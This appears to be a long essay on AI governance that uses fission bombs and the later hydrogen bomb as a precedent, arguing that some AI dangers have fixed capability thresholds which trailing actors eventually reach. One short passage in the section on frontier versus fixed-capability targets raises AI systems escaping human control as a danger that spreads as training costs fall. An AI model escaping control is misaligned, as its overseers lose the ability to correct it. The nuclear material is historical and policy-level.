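# First-generation nuclear weapons as a precedent for fixed danger thresholds in AI

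## The frontier-only assumption and the nuclear background

The frontier-only assumption is the view that controlling the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems is enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time, and a trailing actor is any state, company, group or person whose capability lies behind it. Few people defend the assumption in this simple form, but much AI policy relies on something close to it, since many AI safety rules apply only to the few companies that train the largest models.

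Nuclear weapons are an older example of the same problem. The atomic bombs that the United States built and used in 1945 were crude next to the hydrogen bombs that followed within a decade. They were still dangerous after the better weapons arrived, and the worry about countries without nuclear weapons was that they would get any bomb at all. The bomb had an absolute danger threshold, meaning that a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, however far ahead the leader is. Other military technology depends far more on relative advantage, which is capability measured by its distance from the leader or from a rival. An obsolete fighter aircraft flies as well as it ever did but loses to a modern one. Watching the frontier may be enough for AI dangers that depend on relative advantage, but probably not for those with an absolute threshold, and there is no reason to expect every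 AI danger to be of the same kind.

### The case for controlling only the frontier

In its strongest form, the argument is that new dangers appear first in the most capable systems, because they can do things no earlier system could, and that very few actors can afford to build them. On this view, a government can oversee everyone who matters without policing universities, hobbyists or small firms.

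The economics favour regulating only frontier systems. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) confines its preemptive rules to the most sophisticated systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and argues that international governance can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. His argument is based on compute, the computing power used to train a model. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 had in 2019, and he thought another jump of that size possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. No academic group or start-up can raise such sums. AI should also be easier to control than nuclear weapons if judged by the number of suppliers. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use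 goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have between one and three.

Regulators in several places had settled on a training run of 10^26 operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny, and Belfield explains that this number should rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. This is a sensible way to keep the burden on industry low. But a threshold that rises with the frontier will eventually exempt models it once covered, even though those models will be no less capable than they were. Belfield acknowledges that several developments would weaken his case, including significant improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same performance from less compute.

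Pilz, Heim and Brown give the most careful version of the argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They expect the largest investors in compute to encounter dangerous capabilities first, and to stay ahead even as falling costs bring each capability within reach of smaller actors. They therefore conclude that oversight of those investors helps to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". This holds if the most severe risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale deployment. They also advise governments to prepare for a world in which dangerous capabilities are widely available, so the paper is hardly a defence of the frontier-only assumption.

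Pilz and colleagues also admit an exception to the premise that danger starts at the frontier. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Specialised biological tools like it could help someone develop a weapon even though their training compute is far below a compute threshold. A developer may also not notice what its own model can do until the model is in wide use, in which case being first to have a capability gives no warning of it.

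The first proponents of frontier rules already knew all of this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early argument for regulating the most capable models, lists a "Proliferation Problem" alongside the difficulty of predicting capabilities and of deploying models safely.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A policy with a frontier target, such as knowing how fast the leading developers are advancing or limiting how many of them can build world-class computing clusters, can focus on the largest and most expensive systems. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to control a particular ability, for example by keeping people from using AI that would help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The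 first system with that ability may be enormously expensive, but later systems with the same ability will not be.

Toner counts AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure among the fixed-capability targets. She leaves out the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, which she regards as a different kind of problem. Only the most capable systems may be able to escape control at first, but Pilz and colleagues give a reason to think that uncontrollability at a given level of performance is a fixed threshold too. If a leading developer trained a model, found it uncontrollable and never deployed it, falling costs would still spread the ability to train such a model, and a less careful developer could eventually do so.

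### Three conditions under which frontier control suffices

Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at time t, x(t) the capability of some trailing actor, and T the danger threshold, the level of capability sufficient to cause a catastrophe. If we grant the frontier-only view its best case, in which control of the leaders works perfectly, then only trailing actors can cause a catastrophe.

If a trailing actor follows the leader with a delay of L years, then x(t) = F(t − L). When the frontier crosses T at time t₀, the trailing actor crosses it at t₀ + L, regardless of how much progress the leader makes after t₀. The "time" in Pilz and colleagues' "at least for a time" is L.

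Some invented numbers show how misleading the gap can be. Let the frontier start at 1 and double every year, let the trailing actor run two years behind, and set T at 8. The frontier reaches 8 in year three, when the trailing actor is at 2 and the gap is 6. In year five the trailing actor reaches 8 itself. The frontier is by then at 32 and the gap has grown to 24. Anyone who watched only the leader's advantage would have seen it quadruple over exactly the two years in which the trailing actor became dangerous. (Capability has no agreed unit, and on a logarithmic scale the gap would sit still at two doublings. That gives no warning either.)

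The derivation assumes that harm depends on whether x reaches T, that x eventually reaches T, and that T stays fixed. If any of these assumptions is false, frontier-only control could suffice.

The first possibility is that harm depends on the gap between the leader and a trailing actor, F − x. The trailing actor is then dangerous only while it remains within some margin m of the leader, so that F(t) − x(t) < m, and a leader who pulls away makes everyone safer. This condition clearly holds in some fields. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, litigation and the competition for audiences, where all the value lies in beating an opponent. In security, the argument is that defenders with frontier models can defeat attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this argument works to some extent in some cases, which seems about right. It works least well where a technology is offence-dominant,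 meaning that attacking is much easier or more reliable than defending. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that current safeguards largely require proprietary models to keep a lead over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They also describe how that lead can shrink without any new training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers let it use more computation on each answer.

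Trailing actors might also never reach T. This denial condition requires x(t) < T for all t, however high F climbs, and it could hold if some necessary ingredient stays scarce. For AI, the evidence so far points the other way. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that, on the trends of the time, actors cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by only two to three years, provided that improved algorithms remained widely available. The lag is shorter for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts them less than one year behind leading closed models on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates a lag of only several months. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to dangerous capability, so L for any particular threat could be longer or shorter than these figures.

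The threshold T may be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training, because more people can modify it and its developer no longer controls how they run it. A model that would be tolerable behind a company's safeguards can therefore exceed the threshold once its weights are public. An actor with open weights may have less catching up to do than the raw scores suggest.

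A subtler difficulty with the denial condition is that it matters why trailing actors stay below T. Frontier control is enough if the task is beyond them. But if inspectors and export controls keep them below T, then someone is controlling trailing actors, which the frontier-only assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

T could also rise, because better defences increase the capability that an attacker needs. T then becomes T(t), and safety requires x(t) < T(t) at every moment. This defence condition holds if x starts below T and T rises at least as fast as x. Toner hopes to strengthen defences during the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, through work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing operators of critical infrastructure for attacks. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, uses an economic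 model to reach a compatible conclusion. It finds that export controls and similar tools delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. It recommends that governments use the delay to focus on the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because those may stay scarce after the models become widely available. Defenders are not guaranteed to keep T above x, however, and a large lead at the frontier helps them only if they use it.

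Cases from nuclear history and from AI can test all three conditions. The nuclear cases have an advantage because eighty years is long enough to see what happened to actors who were a generation behind.

### Fission weapons, thermonuclear weapons and fissile material

A fission weapon takes its energy from splitting heavy atoms. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were first-generation nuclear weapons of this kind. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, still contains the older technology: a fission explosion sets off a further stage in which light atoms fuse, and the yield can be far larger. The nuclear frontier is also about more than bigger explosions. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), an inventory compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists yields for current US warheads from 455 kilotons, the equivalent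 of 455,000 tons of TNT, down to settings of 0.3 kilotons. Much of the effort in today's arsenals goes into missiles, submarines and accuracy.

Both generations need fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, by four analysts from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes it as essential to every nuclear explosive, "from first-generation fission weapons to advanced thermonuclear weapons". Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent. International regulators treat 20 per cent as the point where uranium becomes directly usable in weapons, and weapon-grade uranium is usually enriched to more than 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state must separate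 it chemically from the spent fuel.

Fissile material is the bottleneck because scientific knowledge spreads through books and people, but plutonium can't be copied like a file. The panel's list of significant enrichment plants covers just fourteen states, three of which have no plant confirmed to be operating. Russia and the United States hold about 93 per cent of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Because fissile material is scarce and every nuclear weapon needs it, governments can control access to weapons by counting and guarding it.

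Toner uses the same fact to show where the analogy with AI fails. She imagines that the amount of uranium and enrichment needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling year after year. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and advanced plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed that way, she notes, whereas an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

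Scarcity of material only partly explains which states have nuclear weapons. Any state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capacity to produce fissile material. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than the 38.4 tonnes that the United States keeps in or available for weapons. The Japanese stock is civilian and under safeguards, and most of it is stored in France and Britain. Analysts use the term nuclear latency for having the technical ability to build a weapon without having built one. A related measure, breakout time, is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. A latent state's x stays below T partly because of a political decision, which its government can reverse.

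Diplomats distinguish two tasks that the frontier-only assumption treats as one. Nonproliferation means stopping more actors from acquiring a weapon or a dangerous capability, and its main instrument is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Arms control means agreed limits on the weapons of states that already have them, such as those in the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

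### The states with nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The stockpile column covers warheads available for potential use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First nuclear test | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
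| Russia (first test as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | no date listed | 90 | 90 |
| World | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Israel does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal, and the smaller totals are all uncertain. According to SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), North Korea has probably assembled about 60 warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 30 more. North Korea is almost negligible when judged by relative advantage, because it tested its first device 61 years after the United States did and its stockpile is about a sixtieth the size of the American one.

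## Fission bombs after the hydrogen bomb

### The rise and fall of multi-megaton weapons

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and the one it dropped on Nagasaki three days later had a yield of about 21 kilotons. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 140,000 for Hiroshima and from 40,000 to 70,000 for Nagasaki. The low figures come from American studies of the 1940s and the high ones from a Japanese-led reassessment in the 1970s.

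The first US thermonuclear test, code-named Mike, took place at Enewetak atoll in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT (10.4 megatons), about 700 times the yield at Hiroshima. Mike was an experimental installation too heavy for any aircraft to carry, but weapons light enough to carry followed within two years. The Bravo test of March 1954 reached 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima yield. In November 1955 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote to President Eisenhower about a Soviet test of one to five megatons (Strauss, 1955). The largest nuclear explosion was a Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961.

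Yields then came down again. When the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied a superpower war in 1985, they assumed that a large share of the weapons would be under one megaton. Many earlier analyses had included significant numbers of 10- and 20-megaton bombs. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists better guidance as one reason military planners now need much less yield to destroy a target. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of damage grows as the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands half as far from its target can do the same damage with an eighth of the yield.

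### What a thousandfold increase in yield adds

The cube-root rule also explains why Bravo, with a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could not flatten a thousand times the area. If W is the yield in kilotons and r₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion does a certain level of damage, then a larger explosion does the same damage out to

r = r₁ × W^(1/3).

The National Academies put r₁, the radius of heavy building damage from a 1-kiloton bomb, at about 0.28 kilometres. A 15-kiloton bomb therefore does heavy damage out to 0.69 kilometres, an area of 1.5 square kilometres, and a 15-megaton bomb does it out to 6.9 kilometres, an area of 150 square kilometres. The larger bomb has 1,000 times the yield but damages only 100 times the area, because the radius grows as W^(1/3) and the area as W^(2/3).

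| Explosion | Yield | Yield relative to Hiroshima | Blast area relative to Hiroshima, by the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 | 1 |
| Nagasaki, 1945 | 21 kilotons | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Mike, 1952 | 10.4 megatons | 690 | 78 |
| Bravo, 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 | 100 |
| Largest Soviet test, 1961 | 50 megatons | 3,300 | 220 |

A circle of 1.5 square kilometres can cover the centre of a city, and weaker blast still kills people and starts fires well outside it. At Hiroshima the fire burned out about 11 square kilometres. A larger bomb aimed at the same place would also destroy the suburbs and then the farmland beyond them. In a 1949 letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, Senator Brien McMahon urged the president to build the hydrogen bomb. He put Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at 110, and estimated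 that one hydrogen bomb might devastate 1,000 square miles. If it were dropped on Moscow, nearly nine-tenths of the devastated area would lie outside the city. His figures also imply that a single fission bomb of the time could destroy about seven square miles, so about 17 of them would have covered all of Moscow.

Cold War analysts built the two-thirds rule into a measure called equivalent megatonnage, which they used to compare arsenals made up of weapons of different sizes. For N weapons of Y megatons each,

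equivalent megatonnage = N × Y^(2/3).

One Hiroshima bomb has an equivalent megatonnage of 0.015^(2/3), or 0.061, and Bravo has one of 15^(2/3), or 6.1. A hundred Hiroshima bombs thus match one Bravo in blast area, although their combined yield is only 1.5 megatons. If a state could divide Bravo's 15 megatons among a thousand Hiroshima bombs and spread them out so that their circles did not overlap, it would devastate ten times the area that Bravo could. (Some analysts used a square root in place of the two-thirds power for weapons above one megaton, to allow for the area that very large explosions waste. This favours small weapons even more.)

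The rule covers only blast, so it understates the danger of the hydrogen bomb. The area in which heat can start fires grows faster than the blast area. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that the radioactive products of a thermonuclear explosion increase in proportion to its fuel. Bravo's fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat more than 100 kilometres away. Hydrogen bombs were therefore a new kind of danger, but a 15-kiloton explosion would still have the same effects on a city as before.

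### A regional war with Hiroshima-sized bombs

Fission bombs may even have become more dangerous, because their targets have changed. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) estimated what small nuclear weapons would do to modern megacities, where people and economic activity are increasingly concentrated. They assumed that each side in a regional war exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. Estimated deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 16.7 million per country. They also counted 32 countries that neither had nuclear weapons nor were building them, but had enough fissile material for substantial arsenals of such bombs. In the terms used earlier, these latent states' capability had stayed the same while the threshold T fell, because a bomb of a given size kills more people in a denser city.

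A companion paper, *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007), modelled how smoke from the same war would affect the climate. In its scenario, the bombs set cities alight and the separate fires merge into firestorms, whose rising air carries soot to the upper troposphere, roughly ten kilometres up. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, so the soot rises further, into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, and it dims sunlight worldwide for years. With five million tonnes of soot, the model produced an average global cooling of about 1.25 °C that lasted for several years.

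Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) extended the calculation to the food supply in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*. They modeled climate, crops and fisheries in six scenarios, with 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot, and then calculated how many calories each country would have once its stored food ran out. In their smallest war, 100 bombs of 15 kilotons kill about 27 million people directly and leave about 255 million without food by the end of the second year. With 250 bombs of the same size, the number without food exceeds 900 million.

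The paper's best-known result is that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The two-billion figure is a poor guide to first-generation weapons because it comes from scenarios with 100-kiloton warheads, nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The numbers in the previous paragraph apply to Hiroshima-sized bombs, and by those numbers such a war would still be the deadliest in history.

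### The dispute over soot

All the famine figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Earlier researchers had estimated the amount of soot and assumed it would rise that high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire itself, modelling how flames spread through an urban area and how the fire and the air above it affected each other. Only a few per cent of the soot in their simulation reached the stratosphere, and they concluded that a war with 100 small weapons was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling.

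Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen a suburban area with too little fuel and had followed the smoke for too short a time. The fire simulation covered 40 minutes, whereas sunlight takes days to lift soot into the stratosphere. Reisner's team responded with simulations that had far more fuel and still found firestorms unlikely. The findings of a 2020 study led by Benjamin Wagman at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory fell between those of the two groups. Weak fires, with plumes only two to four kilometres high, had a negligible effect on climate, but the effect grew as hotter fires sent more smoke into the upper troposphere. Wagman's team took the figure of five million tonnes of soot from the earlier papers, so their study is evidence only about how high the smoke would rise.

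Evidence from real fires is also inconclusive. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, even though the bomb was more powerful. According to the National Academies, the likely reasons include less fuel, firebreaks, and hills that shielded buildings from the heat. They also used the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 as a test and calculated that about 28 per cent of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Some nuclear war simulations assumed that the smoke was pure black carbon, which absorbs the most sunlight and rises fastest. Black carbon made up about 2.5 per cent of the Australian smoke in the simulation that best matched its observed rise.

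The choice of targets may matter as much as the physics. The 2025 National Academies report includes a scenario for a regional war with 150 warheads of about 20 kilotons each, but only 20 of them explode in or next to urban areas. The other 130 explode over military and similar targets, where there is generally less to burn. The committee reasoned that each side would first try to destroy the other's remaining weapons. Toon's group assumed that a small country would aim at cities to do as much damage as it could with few bombs. That assumption seems more plausible for a new nuclear state whose missiles are too few or too inaccurate to threaten an enemy's bases than for India and Pakistan today.

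The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not attach a climate outcome to any scenario. They concluded that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next and are still too large for precise estimates. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies largely disagree with those at the weapons laboratories. He sides with the universities and thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the risk. They may have such an interest, but that is not evidence about how a city burns. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

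If Reisner's team is right, a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would be a regional rather than a global catastrophe, but it would still kill millions of people in each country. So fission weapons have an absolute danger threshold whether or not they can cause nuclear winter, although the scale of the harm beyond that threshold does depend on nuclear winter. Neither side's argument depends on which generation of weapon starts the fires. The National Academies treat the difference between fission and thermonuclear warheads as "not pertinent" to environmental effects at a given yield. Bombs of any size can start fires, although only large explosions can throw their own debris straight into the stratosphere.

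### The 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb

There was a serious case that relative advantage mattered between the United States and the Soviet Union. American officials debated it in the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, when they had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super".

The General Advisory Committee had already estimated that a super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb but damage only 20 to 100 times the area, as the two-thirds rule predicts. All eight members present opposed a crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, while Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi would have made this conditional on a Soviet pledge. But in the same report, the committee called for studies of how to expand the production of fissile material and for more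 work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. On military grounds, the majority argued that if the Soviet Union used a super, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs "would be comparably effective".

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. In *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*, Lilienthal (1949) forwarded a memorandum in which all five commissioners accepted that, by 1956, hydrogen bombs might not let the United States destroy a much larger area in retaliation than fission bombs built with the same effort. Lilienthal called the difference in damage to Russia insignificant. Gordon Dean, in the minority, thought a single weapon able to obliterate Moscow might still deter an attack.

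McMahon thought that opponents of the super contradicted themselves by calling it uniquely terrible while also saying that it would add little to the existing arsenal. He asked why they singled it out if it added so little. But the two claims are compatible. A weapon can be of little use against a country with only two or three cities large enough to need it, and still be frightening because nothing limits its size. The advisers believed both, and McMahon reported their point about the cities.

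His military case was harder to dismiss. He calculated that it would take 23 fission bombs to match a super that destroyed 150 square miles, and 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000. An attacker who used half a dozen supers against the largest industrial areas could use hundreds of fission bombs against the enemy's air and sea bases. The attack would be over in hours or days and might leave the victim little to retaliate with. A super could also miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. On this argument, the advisers' large stock of atomic bombs offered less security than it seemed to, because the bombs would have to survive the first attack to be used in reprisal.

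The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon while the United States did not. They also expected large thermonuclear weapons to use uranium ore and production plants more efficiently for each square mile of damage. The General Advisory Committee had been unsure whether the super would be cheaper or more expensive per square mile. Strauss, then an ordinary member of the commission, argued more generally in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the country must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He cited the ratios that had once governed the size of the great powers' navies, though such ratios suit battleships, which fight one another, better than bombs aimed at cities.

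Truman sided with the programme's supporters. On 31 January, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the super. McMahon's forecast of success in early 1952 was only a few months too optimistic. The advisers had doubted that the Soviet Union would necessarily have a super within a decade, but it tested a true one in six years. The physicist Herbert York nevertheless judged their advice basically correct in a later article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. One piece of evidence for this is the 500-kiloton fission bomb that the United States tested two weeks after Mike. By the two-thirds rule, it could devastate about ten times the area that the Hiroshima bomb could, so the country would have had a formidable means of reprisal without any hydrogen bomb.

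Even advocates of the hydrogen bomb did not believe it made fission bombs obsolete. McMahon told Truman that the prospect of devastating 1,000 square miles in one strike "does not decrease the danger from ordinary fission bombs". He wanted the hydrogen bomb because it might affect the balance between two nuclear powers, and he still wanted international control of both weapons.

### Delivery, survival and numbers

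McMahon's argument holds for the number of weapons that arrive. Suppose a state has N bombs, a fraction s of them survive an enemy's first strike, and a fraction p of the survivors reach their targets. The expected number of explosions is then N × s × p. A more advanced rival can reduce s with accurate missiles that destroy bombs on the ground, and p with air or missile defences, but it can't reduce the damage done by each bomb that arrives.

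If a state had 60 warheads, about as many as North Korea has, and a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them and half of the rest failed to get through, three would still explode. To bring the expected number below one, the rival would have to stop more than 59 of the 60, and even then one might get through. Relative advantage matters because a large enough lead raises the number of weapons that a trailing state needs. But the trailing state doesn't have to match the leader, only to keep enough weapons out of reach to cause unacceptable damage.

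This helps to explain why the superpowers competed so hard over bombers, submarines and accuracy after they had far more explosive power than they needed to destroy each other's cities. The National Academies put the peak of the US stockpile at 31,255 weapons, in 1967, and the Soviet peak at about 39,000, in the 1980s. These numbers make more sense if each side was trying to threaten the other's weapons and to have plenty of its own left after an attack, since destroying cities could not require so many.

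A better arsenal may also deter an opponent from using weapons that it could deliver, as Dean hoped. Deterrence requires an enemy whom the leader can identify and who fears retaliation, and it changes the enemy's decision but not its capability. Neither accuracy nor air defence helps much against a bomb that arrives by some other route. The commissioners warned in 1949 that delivery by ship might leave the United States more vulnerable to the super than Russia was, and McMahon imagined an innocent-looking Dominican merchant ship bringing one into New York harbour. A fission bomb could arrive the same way, without a long-range bomber or a missile.

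## The Soviet bomb of 1949: catching up by espionage

The Soviet Union was the first trailing actor to reach the nuclear threshold, testing a fission bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Chernyshev (2025), who works at Russia's nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, counts 235 American weapons in 1949, up from 6 in 1945. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms. The American lead had grown every year until the Soviet Union got the bomb, much as in the earlier invented example, where the gap widens while the trailing actor approaches T.

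The Soviet bomb was dangerous despite that lead. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, lists the test among the causes of NSC 68, an April 1950 U.S. government report that called for massive military spending. He also thinks it emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. Yet the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951.

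The United States tried to protect its monopoly by keeping the bomb's design secret and by buying up the world's uranium. The secrets leaked almost at once, but the uranium shortage was an obstacle for the Soviets.

### What the spies told Moscow

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the main leaks. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. In March 1943 spies told Moscow that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. This corrected a serious mistake by Soviet physicists, who had calculated in 1940 that reactors needed enriched uranium, which they could not produce.

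The most detailed information came from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents in October 1944, nine months before its first test. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had arrived with the British mission, gave them a detailed account in October 1945. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information on components, and George Koval reported from the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One Soviet estimate put the total material received at 10,000 typewritten pages.

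Soviet leaders were slow to use the intelligence. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says nothing happened when the MAUD summary reached Moscow. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

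Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, read the stolen papers but could not tell his colleagues where they came from. Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. In a 1943 letter that Chernyshev quotes, he wrote that the spies' material had "enormous, invaluable importance for our state and science".

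### Why the first Soviet bomb copied an American one

Kurchatov's team could probably have designed a bomb without help. Two of its leading members, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had worked on chain reactions since 1939. By 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium rather than tons, which was also the crucial finding of the British committee.

But Khariton, who became head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that they were under pressure to build the bomb quickly, so he and Kurchatov chose the plutonium design they had information about. It had already worked twice, in the New Mexico test of July 1945 and at Nagasaki. The scientists might have lost their lives if their bomb had failed. They told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and used the same list to hand out honours after it succeeded. Holloway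 doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

The Soviets' choice of design also depended on the material available. Holloway says their first device would have been a uranium bomb if they had been able to enrich uranium in time, but they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report in Papers Past, attributes that range to Gordon Dean, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who was speaking only of Fuchs. Burr also writes of a year or two and cites Holloway, whose view the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives more loosely as "months or even years". Ord repeats the range and adds that nobody can know for sure. The agreement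 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these writers rely on the same historians and none offers a calculation.

Richard Rhodes, one of the historians Ord cites, gives a reason for his estimate of two years. Moscow learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth Report. This official account of the bomb project covered plutonium production but left out key details of the weapon.

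The Soviet Union could do little with its head start, which weakens this argument. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Chernyshev argues that even a government decision to speed up the work before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the country lacked natural uranium. His institute has an interest in crediting Soviet scientists rather than spies, but Holloway, who has no such interest, describes the same shortage.

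It helps to separate two dates. Let d be the date when a project has a workable design, and m the date when it has enough fissile material for a bomb. The earliest possible date for the first bomb is then

max(d, m),

which means whichever date is later. A stolen design makes d earlier, but it brings the bomb forward only if d would otherwise have fallen after m. Moscow had a detailed design by October 1945 and tested its copy 46 months later. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had taken about three years from the start of full-scale funding to Hiroshima, with no design to copy. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. He missed that date by two years, and problems with the first plutonium production reactor closed it for one of them.

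The design may still have saved time, because d partly depends on m. Fuchs reported a property of plutonium that made a bomb harder to design, and Soviet scientists could not have measured it themselves because they had no plutonium. Without his report, they might have discovered the problem only after their reactors had produced plutonium, and then had to redesign the bomb while the plutonium sat unused. This seems a better reason than the head start Rhodes stresses to think that the design saved a year or more.

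### What stolen information could not replace

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get uranium for a bomb. A Soviet mission to occupied Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide that spring, and Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. American troops had meanwhile removed 1,000 tons from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone. The Soviet authorities did not learn of very large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany until 1946.

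Mining the uranium took an enormous amount of labour. Soviet figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some capacity, nearly five times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, prisoners worked the deposits in Soviet Central Asia, and very few of them were ever freed.

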